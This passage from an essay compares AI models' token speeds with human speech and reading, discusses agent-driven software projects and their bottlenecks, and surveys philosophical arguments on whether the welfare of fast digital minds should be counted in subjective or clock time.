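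Reading memory no longer seems to be the main limit at the highest speeds. Based on Cerebras's figures, each chip in a CS-4 could read its entire memory in about a microsecond, but the system takes about 230 microseconds per token. The rest of the time presumably goes to arithmetic, moving data within and between chips, and working through the model's layers, which have to run one after another.

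Speed also costs money. Erdil's model calculates the fastest serial speed available at each cost per token, by varying how many chips share the work and how many conversations they handle together. Beyond a certain point, a provider can speed up each reply only by making each token more expensive. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI charges 2.5 times its standard rate for priority service on GPT-5.5, which raises the price of a million output tokens from $30 to $75. Hanson expected a subjective hour of an emulation's work to cost about the same over a wide range of speeds, but running a language model faster on a given machine already costs more. Better hardware can make language models both faster and cheaper. Cerebras says the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as its predecessor and processes up to ten times as many tokens per unit of energy.

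### Two forecasts of AI speed

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt estimated that a large language model in 2030 would process words five times as fast as a human, with a range from half to 20 times human speed. He based his forecasts on the speed of existing systems, projections of computing power and data, and possible improvements in parallel processing.

Steinhardt's central estimate was close to the speed models could already reach. A comment under *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reports that a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 ran at about 3,000 tokens per minute soon after release and about 1,200 later. The slower speed is 900 words per minute, or six times the speed of speech. DeepSeek V4 Pro now runs at 15 times the speed of human reading and 23 times the speed of speech, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast is far above Steinhardt's range. His estimate therefore looks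 too low, although models in 2030 could be much larger, which would slow them down.

A year later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a higher figure in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagined a powerful AI that could take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. This was roughly the speed of models at the time, which he said could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. For a 500-word page, that is about 60 times as fast as a person reads silently and nearly 40 times as fast as a person types. He noted that larger models tended to be slower, that better chips made models faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

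Amodei's range still fits ordinary services, which are near the top of it when compared with typing. It is too low for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on every comparison in the table, because specialized chips have recently increased speeds faster than larger models have reduced them. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the range and warns that the physical world and other software may hold the AI back. Neither he nor Steinhardt was estimating how much a model experiences.

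### Many copies and finished work

Both forecasts also involve running many copies of a model at once. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, which works through some implications of Steinhardt's forecast, separates the speed of each copy from the number of copies. Multiplying the two gives throughput. As in case B, extra copies help much more with many independent jobs than with one long job in which every step depends on the last.

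A recent software project shows what many fast copies can do. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, one of its engineers used AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running other programs) to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed code, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The agents translated 535,496 lines and got the new version through Bun's whole test suite in 11 days.

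Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. On that estimate, the 64 agents, which took 11 days, finished 33 times sooner. But they worked around the clock and put in about 17,000 hours, while three engineers each working 1,800 hours a year would have put in 5,400. Each agent did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer, even though it could write far faster. Some of this gap comes from having two agents check everything. The comparison is rough, since nobody did the job by hand and Sumner works for Anthropic, which made the model he used.

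The agents also spent much of their time not writing. They produced 690 million tokens over 11 days, which is about 730 per second in total, or 11 per second for each of the 64 agents. If the pre-release version of Fable 5 that Sumner used ran at about 68 tokens per second, a typical agent was writing about a sixth of the time.

In everyday software work, the gains are smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, according to the company, AI was writing about 90% of them.

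The researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect was lower, at 1.46 times, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work, but these results make it unlikely that output rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

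### Waiting for people, machines and experiments

At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to check. The company coped largely by using automated reviews, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

In the Bun project, the delays came mostly from other software. A single slow search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes. Agents undid each other's changes until Sumner banned the commands responsible. He also limited how often they could run the compiler, which turns source code into a working program. Some tests took over a minute. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first version of the code in about two days. Getting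 it to compile, run and pass its tests took most of the other nine days.

A standard formula shows how much these delays matter. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the agents had written the first version of Bun instantly, the project would still have taken nine days, making it only 1.2 times as fast. A research project that spends half its time on experiments cannot go more than twice as fast, however quickly an AI thinks, unless the experiments also speed up.

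Amodei makes the same point about biology. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years, and one experiment often has to finish before researchers can design the next. Still, he expects that major discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, partly because they could work on many discoveries in parallel. An AI could also find ways to replace slow experiments with faster ones.

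An emulation keeps thinking while it waits, but a language model usually computes nothing while waiting for a test result or a user's reply. If the model has any experiences, there is no obvious reason to think it has them during the wait.

### Tokens and experience

Even in humans, word output is a poor measure of experience. An auctioneer who speaks 300 words per minute does not experience life twice as fast as someone who speaks 150, and someone listening in silence has plenty of experiences without producing any words.

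Counting tokens also has other problems as a way to measure speed. A token can be a comma or a whole word, and two models may divide the same sentence differently. Large models usually do more computation per token than small ones. With speculative decoding, a large model can produce the same text in fewer runs, so counting runs gives a different speed estimate from counting tokens. Nobody has matched a language model's tokens to moments of human thought, as one could match events in a brain emulation to events in a brain.

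It is also unclear when a language model would be having experiences. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that the computer can stop after any token and resume much later without affecting the rest of the reply. An animal can't stop in this way, since if it paused while fleeing a predator, it would be caught.

Suppose a model writes 6,000 tokens during an hour-long conversation, at 100 tokens per second. It spends only one minute of that hour writing. The text contains about 4,500 words, which a person would take half an hour to speak. For the model, the conversation may have lasted an hour, a minute or half an hour, and its measured speed doesn't determine which.

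Shanahan thinks a model's design allows its experience of the present, if it has any, to include some of the recent past and near future rather than only an isolated instant, because each run takes in the earlier text and predicts what comes next. But consecutive tokens can be completely different, whereas an animal usually perceives much the same scene from one moment to the next. Humans notice change against this stable background, and Shanahan suggests that without it, the model's experience might not include change as humans know it. He also thinks people might come to call such systems conscious and still find that questions about how time passes for them have no answer.

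The number of possible subjects is also uncertain. One running program may process a hundred users' conversations together. Shanahan considers several things that a model's "I" might refer to, including the model itself, the running program and a single conversation. An hour of serving 100 users is one hour in one life if the subject is the running program, but 100 hours spread over 100 lives if each conversation is a subject.

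Shanahan offers these as ways of talking about AI systems rather than as discoveries about them, and he had in mind chatbots from early 2024, without tools or long chains of reasoning. The agents that translated Bun worked on longer tasks and received test results from outside, which may have given them more continuity. But they still wrote one token at a time and paused whenever they had to wait.

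### What to use as *k*

For predicting work, the best figure is the measured speed-up on the task in question, including delays. For calculating welfare, one needs an extra assumption. Let *r* be a model's writing speed divided by the speed of human speech, and let *e* be the amount of mental life that goes with each of its words, relative to a word spoken by a human. Then

*k* = *r* × *e*.

Although *r* is easy to measure, nobody knows the value of *e*, which is zero if the system has no experiences. Using *r* as *k* assumes that *e* is 1, meaning that each word comes with as much experience as it would for a human speaker. On that assumption, an ordinary large model in late 2026 has a *k* of about 20 while writing and zero while waiting.

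GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 would have a *k* of 1,320, higher than the 1,000 of case A. This is no reason to think that case A already exists, because Cerebras reached that speed with a relatively small model, and producing words faster is not evidence that each word involves as much mental life as a word produced by a human.

Estimates of subjective time for the Bun project depend heavily on *e*. If we treat code like English, 690 million tokens come to about 520 million words, which a person would need six and a half years to say without stopping. If *e* is 1, the agents experienced six and a half subjective years between them. If *e* is 0.01, they experienced about 24 days, and if *e* is zero, none. A valuation that includes today's language models should therefore give results for several values of *e*, including zero.

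## The case for measuring welfare in subjective time

We can use an estimate of *k* to convert clock years into subjective years, but we still have to decide which to count when measuring welfare. Many people find it obvious that we should count subjective years. The best-known arguments for this have gaps, but counting clock years has consequences that are hard to accept.

### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

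Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version of this view, the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, is that when an experience's length "is of basic normative significance, it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

The word "basic" limits the principle to cases where length matters in itself, not only through its effects. Suppose an emulation at *k* = 1,000 is miserable for a subjective week and, as a result, answers a customer ten minutes late. The principle counts the misery as lasting a week, but it doesn't cover the delay, which matters only because of its effect on the customer, who experiences time at the normal human rate.

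The principle also doesn't specify how often or how much duration matters. Someone who thinks a pain is only as bad as its worst moment could accept the principle but never need to apply it. Most hedonists agree with Jeremy Bentham that a pleasure or pain counts for more the longer it lasts. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) points out that Bentham never said which kind of duration he meant.

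Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose that two minds with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This doesn't tell us how to measure suffering either, since two people of equal status can suffer different amounts.

### Simone's life at different speeds

The main argument for subjective time comes from imagining the same life at several speeds. Mogensen, who rejects the argument, describes a woman, Simone, whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record everything that happens in it from birth, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recording to simulate her whole life on a computer. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, each simulation creates a new person with exactly Simone's experiences.

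Suppose Simone lived for 80 years and once had toothache for a day.

| Life | *k* | Clock length of the life | Clock length of the toothache | Subjective length of the toothache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simone | 1 | 80 years | 1 day | 1 day |
| Fast replay | 701,280 | 1 hour | 0.12 seconds | 1 day |
| Slow replay | 0.1 | 800 years | 10 days | 1 day |

If a pain is bad in proportion to its clock length, the toothache is seven million times worse in the slow replay than in the fast one, although neither copy could notice any difference. Many people find this absurd. Their reasoning has five steps:

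1. Every replay contains the same experiences as Simone's life, in the same order.
2. As far as feeling goes, every replay is therefore as good a life as Simone's.
3. The clock length of each pain and pleasure differs between replays, while its subjective length stays the same.
4. The best explanation of equal welfare despite different clock lengths is that welfare depends on subjective length.
5. So, where the length of an experience matters to welfare, one should measure it in subjective time.

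Step 2 needs the phrase "as far as feeling goes" because other things may also affect how well a life goes. For instance, a slow copy with human friends would outlive them all, which might be bad for her apart from how it felt.

The amount of mental processing and the felt duration of each experience are the same in every replay, so Simone's case gives no reason to choose one measure over the other when they differ.

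Some philosophers would object to step 1. Mogensen attributes to Phillips the view that an experience can represent a length of time only by lasting that long. On this view, the copy couldn't experience a one-minute song as lasting a minute, because the song takes about 86 microseconds in the fast replay. Mogensen calls the view controversial and accepts step 1 for the sake of argument. He also grants that step 4 is plausible if step 2 is true, but he objects that nobody has given a good reason to believe step 2.

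### Whether the copies could tell the difference

One reason to believe step 2 is that no copy of Simone could tell how fast she was running. In Vacchablogga's short version of the argument, two experiences that are exactly alike for the people having them are equally good or bad in themselves. Five minutes of pain is therefore no better than ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast.

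"Exactly alike" is hard to define for experiences that take time. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus false memories of five earlier minutes. In the last minute, the subject can't tell which she is having. But the one-minute pain is clearly less bad, and earlier on she could easily have told the difference. Mogensen therefore counts two experiences as exactly alike only if neither subject could know at any point, from how things feel to her then, that her experience has a feature the other lacks at the same point.

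This definition needs a rule for deciding which moments are "the same point". One option is to start a clock at the beginning of each life and compare moments with the same reading. After half an hour, Simone is a newborn baby and the copy in the fast replay is 40 years old, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. Another option is to compare moments at which Simone and the copy have lived through equal amounts of subjective time. Their lives then match perfectly, but only because the rule already favours subjective time. As Mogensen admits, the clock rule is just as biased towards clock time.

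A defender of step 2 might try to avoid choosing a rule. Perhaps it is enough that there is *some* way of pairing the moments of one experience with the moments of the other, such that the subject can't tell paired moments apart. Mogensen answers with a very simple mind. It exists for one second, in constant pain, with no memory beyond the few milliseconds that make up its experience of the present. He then imagines the same mind in the same pain for two seconds. One can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment

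*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

of the longer one. The moment a quarter of a second into the shorter pain goes with the moment half a second into the longer one, and so on to the end. All the paired moments feel the same, so the two pains should be equally bad. But the longer pain is just like the shorter one at every moment and goes on for twice as long, so it is surely worse. Using *f*(*t*) = 28,800*t*, one could show in the same way that a second of pain is no better than eight hours of it.

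This doesn't refute the subjective measure. If the simple mind runs at the same speed in both cases, it goes through twice as much mental activity in two seconds as in one, so people who count subjective time also think the longer pain is worse. An experience can take up subjective time without changing. Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* gives the example of someone who meditates on a single idea for an hour while the relevant parts of the brain stay active.

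The case of constant pain undermines the argument from what the subject can tell. To explain why Simone's replays are equally good when the two constant pains are not equally bad, we have to say that the replays all involve the same amount of underlying activity. Step 2 then depends on a claim about that activity rather than on the copies' inability to notice their speed.

### Whether the same computation means the same welfare

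The theory of computation seems to offer a reason to measure welfare by activity instead of seconds. The Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, doesn't specify how long each step takes. If minds are computations of this kind, and all the replays carry out the same computation, then clock time apparently can't affect how well the copies' lives go.

Mogensen thinks this treats the model's omission of time as a fact about minds. A railway diagram leaves out the distances between stations, but passengers still have to travel them. Critics of computational theories have complained about the omission for decades. Van Gelder and Port argued that thinking happens in real time, so an adequate theory has to describe how mental processes unfold in time as well as which ones occur. They also thought it was futile to add time to a model that lacks it. Clark, Weiskopf and Piccinini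 defended computational theories by replying that one can add time quite easily, with assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation.

That reply defends computational theories of mind but weakens the argument about welfare. If even their defenders think timing must be added to the abstract model, we can't conclude that timing is irrelevant just because the model omits it. But someone could use the brain's timing to explain how quickly people react and still deny that it affects how bad a pain is. Mogensen's objection therefore removes one reason for thinking that Simone's copies are equally well off, without giving any reason to think they aren't.

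One reply to Mogensen does not assume that the brain is a computer. It compares two physically identical brains that go through the same events, one in half the time. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and the gaps between firings are half as long. It seems that any plausible theory of consciousness and value should imply the same total of pleasure and pain in both.

Mogensen's objection also applies to some versions of this reply. Someone might count the two brains as equally well off because a model represents both as the same physical states in the same order, but that model also omits time. Others might find it obvious that the brains are equally well off, without deriving this from a model. That intuition is a reasonable starting point, though it won't persuade anyone who lacks it.

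It is also hard to find a physical example, because nobody knows how to make every process in a living brain run exactly twice as fast. Relativity can't provide one, because the proper time would be the same for both brains. Emulations make a better test, because their speeds can differ as measured by a clock beside the computer.

### Pauses and slow computers

Shiller's puzzle about the computation paused for 1,000 years is awkward for people who measure welfare in clock time, because they seem to have to say that the pause could make a pain last 1,000 years longer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* also quotes his question about whether experiences would come and go in a computer that takes a millennium over each tick of its clock and sits motionless for centuries.

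Bostrom argues for measuring welfare in subjective time by comparing slow uploads to paused ones. He thinks that keeping an upload in storage does not make its desires any more important. A slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every clock cycle. So if he is right about pauses, running slowly does not make an upload's desires more important either.

Bostrom was writing about desires, but the argument also applies to pain. Suppose an emulation is in pain for 10,000 steps and the computer takes 0.1 milliseconds to run each one, so the pain lasts one second. If the computer waits 0.1 milliseconds after every step, the pain lasts two seconds. The emulation is paused for half of that time, so it is hard to see how the pain could be worse.

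Suppose one computer takes 0.1 milliseconds over each step and then waits 0.1 milliseconds, while another takes 0.2 milliseconds over each step and never waits. People who count clock time can agree that the waiting adds no pain, as long as they count only the time when the experience is going on. But then the pain would be twice as bad on the slower computer, even though both computers go through the same 10,000 steps in the same two seconds.

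On a real chip, it isn't clear which of these is happening, because many transistors switch early in each cycle and then hold their state until the next. The badness of a pain shouldn't depend on how a chip divides each cycle between switching and holding. This is probably a better argument for subjective time than either defence of step 2, because it doesn't require matching up moments or claiming that computation is timeless.

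Measuring welfare in subjective time assumes that a mind stays the same when its timing changes. Ritchie and Klein's *Computing in the nick of time* begins with the usual picture of computing, in which an adding machine works well if it produces the right sums. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, they argue that correct timing is part of the task in real-time computing. For example, a controller for a car's brakes fails if it calculates the right pressure a second too late. If minds are like this, a very slow copy of Simone might not have her mind.

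*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* treats the importance of timing as an addition to functionalism, the view that a system's computational organisation determines its consciousness. A digital computer could still be conscious if it met the timing requirements. There is some reason to add such requirements, because if someone wrote out all the steps of an algorithm in order along a wall, most people would deny that the wall was computing anything.

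Even if timing matters in this way, it doesn't follow that we should measure pain in clock time. Perhaps what matters is the timing of the mind's events relative to one another and to its surroundings. A replay that speeds up Simone's surroundings along with her brain preserves this relative timing. Or perhaps exact durations matter, so that a signal has to take a certain number of milliseconds. A fast replay might then have different experiences from Simone's, or none. On either view, it would be wrong to say that a replay at *k* = 1,000 has the same experiences as Simone but only a thousandth of their value.

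### Choosing between equal lives of different lengths

We can also test the principle by imagining a choice between lives. Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, gives two examples, both set in 2400. In one, a group on a lifelong space voyage is about to split between two spacecraft, which will never again communicate with each other or with Earth. The spacecraft will orbit different massive bodies, which slow time by different amounts. A passenger's life will therefore take less Earth time on one spacecraft than on the other, but just as many interesting things will happen in it.

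In the other example, a patient has an incurable disease. She can choose between two drugs, and either will put her in a coma, with wonderful dreams, until she dies. The first keeps her alive for, say, ten weeks. The second keeps her alive for 20, but her brain works at half the rate, so both give her ten subjective weeks of dreams. Her friends and family will never know about her illness, and there is no chance of a cure. Conitzer argues that people facing either choice should be "(close to) indifferent".

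Only the choice between drugs separates subjective time from clock time. The two lives in space are equally long by the passengers' own clocks, so people who measure experiences in proper time would also be indifferent between them. The two drugs, however, give the patient different amounts of time by a clock at her bedside.

Some people will still prefer the drug that gives 20 weeks. This could be a habit, since living longer usually means more time with family and a better chance of a cure, both of which Conitzer has excluded. Replacing the dreams with nightmares is one way to check. Anyone who prefers 20 slow weeks of good dreams because they contain more happiness should be just as keen to avoid 20 slow weeks of nightmares. A person who is indifferent between the drugs in both versions is measuring welfare by subjective time.

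Conitzer also suggests, more speculatively, measuring this kind of time in "superseconds". Each mental operation would take one supersecond, however long it took by the clock, so the patient would have the same number of superseconds left with either drug.

### Desires

The arguments so far have been about how experiences feel. Some philosophers instead think that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, even if the person never finds out. Time can matter on this view too. Mogensen cites Dorsey, who thinks that longer-held desires matter more because satisfying them improves more moments of a person's life. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, a desire's weight is proportional to its subjective duration.

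He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who live for only two hours. Alice spends both hours wanting a certain wall to be yellow. Bob wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. Long after they die, someone must paint the wall one colour. If duration didn't matter, all three colours would be equally good, because each would satisfy one desire. But yellow would give Alice everything she ever wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half. Treating these results as equal would favour Bob merely because he changed his mind.

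Bostrom measures the difference by dividing each life into short subjective periods, such as minutes, and giving the desire in each period the same weight. Yellow gets 120 units, while blue and green get 60 each. If two more people share Bob's desires, blue and green get 180 units each, which is more than yellow. (Bostrom gives 160, which seems to be a slip.) If Alice were an emulation at *k* = 1,000, her two hours would contain 120,000 subjective minutes, and it would take 2,000 people like Bob to match her.

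Besides the stored upload, Bostrom supports using subjective minutes with the example of a man who wants it to be ethically important that he becomes king. If a desire gained weight with clock time, he could fall into a dreamless sleep for many thousands of years and wake with a desire that overrode everyone else's objections. People revived after years in a freezer would likewise deserve special treatment just for having been there.

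This is a good reason not to count dreamless sleep, but it doesn't show that a faster thinker's desires should count for more. One could give each person the same total weight and spread it over that person's life. All of Alice's weight would go to yellow, while Bob's would be split equally between blue and green. Yellow would still win, but speeding Alice up would not give it more weight. Bostrom rejects this sort of view because a desire held throughout a two-hour life would count no more than one held throughout a one-minute life.

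For some desires, though, equal weight seems right. Suppose two people both want to marry and both want less suffering in the world, but one thinks twice as fast. It is far from obvious that the faster thinker's desires should count double, because they are about how the world is, and thinking faster doesn't give her a bigger stake in that.

Bostrom's rule looks stranger when a mind changes speed. Suppose an emulation runs at *k* = 1,000 for one clock year and wants its memoirs published throughout. It then slows to human speed and spends the next century wanting them destroyed. Under his rule, the wish to publish outweighs the wish to destroy, because it lasted 1,000 subjective years and the other lasted 100.

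Bostrom discusses the similar case of a sailor who always wanted a burial at sea but, in his last week, asked to be buried beside his wife. He suggests that the later desire may be better informed, or may reveal what the sailor really wanted all along. If neither is true, and desires are all that matter, he accepts that the sailor should be buried at sea.

Most desires are out of mind most of the time, so it matters whether a desire counts when it isn't conscious. Bostrom is inclined to count only conscious desires, because he finds it odd to suppose that a man's wish to visit the moon counts while the man dreams about chess but not while he sleeps without dreaming. If Bostrom is right, a fast mind's wish gains weight only during the subjective time that the mind spends consciously wanting it.

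### What each side has to accept

People who measure welfare in subjective time must accept that very brief events can matter enormously. For a mind running at *k* = 10⁶, one clock second of agony lasts more than 11 subjective days. A fault in a data centre could cause more suffering than a human's week-long illness and be over before anyone noticed. Those who use subjective time also need to explain how to measure an amount of mental life without a clock, and why that amount should determine how bad a pain is. Mogensen concludes that no theory he knows of does this convincingly, although he has no proof that none could.

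If welfare is measured in clock time, slowing down a computer can double the value of a happy emulation's life without giving it any extra experiences. It also follows that putting an emulation through 80 subjective years of torture in one clock hour would cause only as much suffering as an hour of equally intense torture causes a human.

The result about torture is harder to believe than anything that follows from counting subjective time, at least for emulations, where *k* has a clear meaning. But one could consistently count pains and pleasures in subjective time while giving each person's wishes about the world the same weight at any speed.

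## What subjective duration could consist in, and whether it matters

Mogensen knows of no theory that shows why subjective time should matter to welfare. For each theory of subjective time, he identifies what, on that theory, makes one experience feel longer than another, then asks whether more of it would make a pain worse if the pain's intensity and clock duration stayed the same.

Whether felt duration measures welfare matters even for minds that all run at human speed. Time tends to drag for people in pain and to pass quickly for people enjoying themselves. If felt duration does measure welfare, an hour of pain counts for more than an hour of equally intense pleasure. Some philosophers believe that pain outweighs pleasure in this way, and Mogensen points out that felt duration would explain why, at least if they mean hours of clock time.

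Comparing different kinds of mind is harder, because a fast digital mind in its usual surroundings needn't feel that time is passing slowly. Mogensen looks for whatever changes inside one person when time seems to slow down, then asks whether the normal level of that feature differs between minds. More than one kind of change could make time seem slow, so several theories could be true at once.

### Speed of thought

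Mogensen uses the name "cognitivism" for Arstila and Phillips's theory that outside events seem slow when conscious thought speeds up. The two philosophers differ on how people notice the change. Phillips seems to hold that people are directly aware of their thoughts speeding up. Arstila thinks they notice indirectly, because they can shift their attention, react and begin new actions more often than usual while an outside event unfolds.

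The main evidence comes from accidents. In *Memories of being injured and patients' care trajectory after physical trauma*, a driver whose car skidded off the motorway recalls a thousand thoughts coming and going. Arstila finds such reports credible because people in danger often save their own lives through complicated actions that would be hard at an ordinary pace of thought. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four possible explanations: the senses record more data, the brain samples more of it, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores it more densely. Arstila and Phillips favour faster processing, perhaps with more sampling. If the explanation is denser memory, the accident seemed long only in retrospect.

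In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) dropped people 31 metres into a net while they looked at a small display of rapidly alternating digits. The fall took about two and a half seconds. The participants read the digits no better than on the ground, although they judged their own fall to have lasted 36% longer than other people's.

The result is weaker evidence against cognitivism than it seems, because Arstila and Phillips expect thought to speed up, not vision. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, a 2020 review by Jason Schukraft, adds that the study had only 20 participants, who knew the fall was safe. The review also describes an experiment by Hagura and colleagues in which vision seemed to speed up. Just before people made a quick reaching movement, a light's flicker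 looked slower to them, and they detected more of the letters that flashed past.

Mogensen's objection doesn't depend on how these experiments turn out. Even if thought does speed up in a crash, he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts, memories and imaginings move faster compared with outside events. He accepts that dread or close attention can make a pain worse, but they do so by making it more intense rather than longer.

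A digital example supports him. Suppose an emulation at *k* = 1,000 has a headache while it watches a street through a camera. Relative to the people it sees, its thoughts run 1,000 times faster than a human's would. When it turns to a virtual street that runs at its own pace, that ratio falls to 1. The headache surely doesn't become a thousand times less bad. But the emulation does the same amount of thinking per clock second in both places, so people who count subjective time can measure it by that amount instead of the ratio.

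One might also object that Mogensen's test is unfair, because pain matters even though describing it as neurons firing doesn't make it sound important. Mogensen replies that it is controversial whether pain is nothing more than neurons firing. He adds that people know from their own experience what is bad about pain, but have only a vague idea of felt duration. If the best account of a vague idea makes it look unimportant, he thinks its vagueness probably made it seem important.

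### Defending the speed of thought

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that felt duration depends on the speed of thought but argues that Mogensen dismisses it too quickly. When people imagine thinking faster, they usually imagine a racing mind, which doesn't seem to make a headache longer. But suppose someone speeds up your mental processes one at a time. At some point you stop noticing racing thoughts, and the world seems to go into slow motion. According to the draft, this happens when the change reaches the thoughts that do the perceiving, which are part of you rather than something you observe.

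The draft then distinguishes two ways of thinking about welfare. On the "container view", what matters is how much welfare there is in the universe, and people are the containers that hold it. On the "subject view", welfare matters because it happens to someone. If *E*(*t*) is the level of welfare at clock time *t*, the container view naturally leads to the total

∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*.

The subject view instead asks how much welfare happens over each stretch of the subject's mental life. If *T*(*t*) is how far the subject's stream of thought has advanced by time *t*, the total is

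∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*.

For an emulation at a steady speed, *T*′(*t*) equals *k*. If the mind in case A has a constant welfare level of 1, its ten years are worth 10 on the first formula and 10,000 on the second.

The weak step is treating the stream of thought as the subject. Mogensen, in reply to this idea, said that people might just as well be their feelings. Suppose engineers make an emulation's reasoning 1,000 times faster but leave everything involved in pain alone. If the subject is the reasoning, each clock second of pain now counts 1,000 times as much, whereas if the subject is the feelings, it counts the same as before. The second answer is more plausible, because the engineers have added thoughts without adding any pain.

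In Case A, every process in the mind speeds up together, so the subject's pace is 1,000 whether one identifies the subject with its thoughts or its feelings. The disagreement matters more for AI systems designed from scratch, whose parts may run at very different speeds.

The draft also has an argument that needs no theory of the subject. In its thought experiment, someone lifts a headset off you, and you remember that your whole life so far was an arcade game that took a few minutes. You really lived through decades of love, work and grief, only faster than the people waiting for their turn. It is hard to accept that those decades mattered only as much as a few minutes of an ordinary game.

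The value of the game apparently comes from what went on during those minutes, although this doesn't tell us which feature of the mental activity matters. The value can't come from a belief about the game's length, since false memories of those decades would give you the same belief without your having lived them. The author admits to being more certain that subjective time matters than of any principle that would explain why.

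### Counting perceptual frames

Experience may be like a film, which seems continuous but consists of separate frames. In the nineteenth century, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested that people measure time by how fast these frames follow one another. In 2014, Merino-Rajme defended a modern version in which each frame, or "quantum", feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer when it takes up more quanta.

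There is some evidence that vision works in frames. Mogensen mentions that a spinning disc can appear to turn backwards, as wheels do in films, even under steady light. In films this happens because the camera records separate images and the wheel makes just under a full turn between them.

Mogensen also describes an experiment by Herzog and colleagues, who showed people a stream of vertical lines, some with a small sideways offset. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were much closer together. This suggests that the brain combined everything that fell within a window of about 450 milliseconds and then started a new window.

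Other researchers connect frames with the brain's alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity that repeats about ten times per second. In *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020) taught 18 people to recognise a 600-millisecond interval and asked whether later intervals were the same length. According to Mogensen, they found that speeding up the rhythm with weak electrical currents made intervals seem longer, while slowing it made them seem shorter.

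*Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception* found a similar connection using an illusion in which people see two flashes when one flash comes with two beeps. In that study, people with longer alpha cycles still saw the illusion when the beeps were further apart.

The evidence has limits. Mioni and colleagues measured judged duration rather than felt duration. Electrical stimulation is also unreliable. In a study described in *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations*, it changed the rhythm in only six of 12 participants. The findings also imply different frame lengths. A minute of pain contains about 133 windows of 450 milliseconds, but 600 alpha cycles of 100 milliseconds.

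Mogensen denies that pain must be worse when it has more frames, even if experience comes in frames. He asks how one would count frames in a mind whose experience is continuous. One could say that the mind has no number of frames, that it has infinitely many, or that it has one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. In the last case, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second, since each would be a single frame. The other two answers also make sensible comparisons impossible.

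Treating each step of a digital simulation as a frame wouldn't help. If programmers halved the step length to make the calculation more accurate, each subjective second would contain twice as many steps, but nobody would think the emulation's pain had doubled.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* raises a different objection. Suppose the frame rate doubles during a conversation while the rest of the brain works at its usual speed. If subjective time then passed twice as fast, the person would experience the conversation before it happened. The extra frames must therefore give a more detailed experience of the same conversation, unless the underlying processing speeds up too. If it does, the faster processing explains the extra subjective time without any help from the frames.

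### Finer detail and worse pain

Frames might still matter indirectly, because a higher frame rate could let someone feel brief peaks in a pain that a slower mind would average out. Some philosophers think each increase in a pain's intensity adds more badness than the last. On that view, feeling the peaks and dips is worse than feeling their average.

For example, suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8. Over two equal moments, a mind that feels each level separately suffers 4 + 64 = 68 units. A mind that averages them feels 5 in both moments and suffers 25 + 25 = 50 units, so the pain is 36% worse for the first mind.

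Mogensen gives two reasons not to rely on this. Nobody knows whether a slower mind would feel the average intensity. And a higher frame rate can't make a pain of constant intensity worse, because there are no peaks to reveal.

The argument also doesn't help with fast emulations. At *k* = 1,000, an emulation in a virtual world that keeps pace with it goes through the same pattern of peaks and dips as a human, only a thousand times faster. It spends the same share of clock time at each intensity as the human does, so its average badness per clock second is the same, however convex the function is.

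### Gaps between frames

Mogensen also suggests that frames might matter because there may be moments of unconsciousness between them. A pain that seems continuous could then consist of short bursts. If time seems slower when the bursts are closer together, pain would fill more of each clock second when time seems slower, which would surely be worse.

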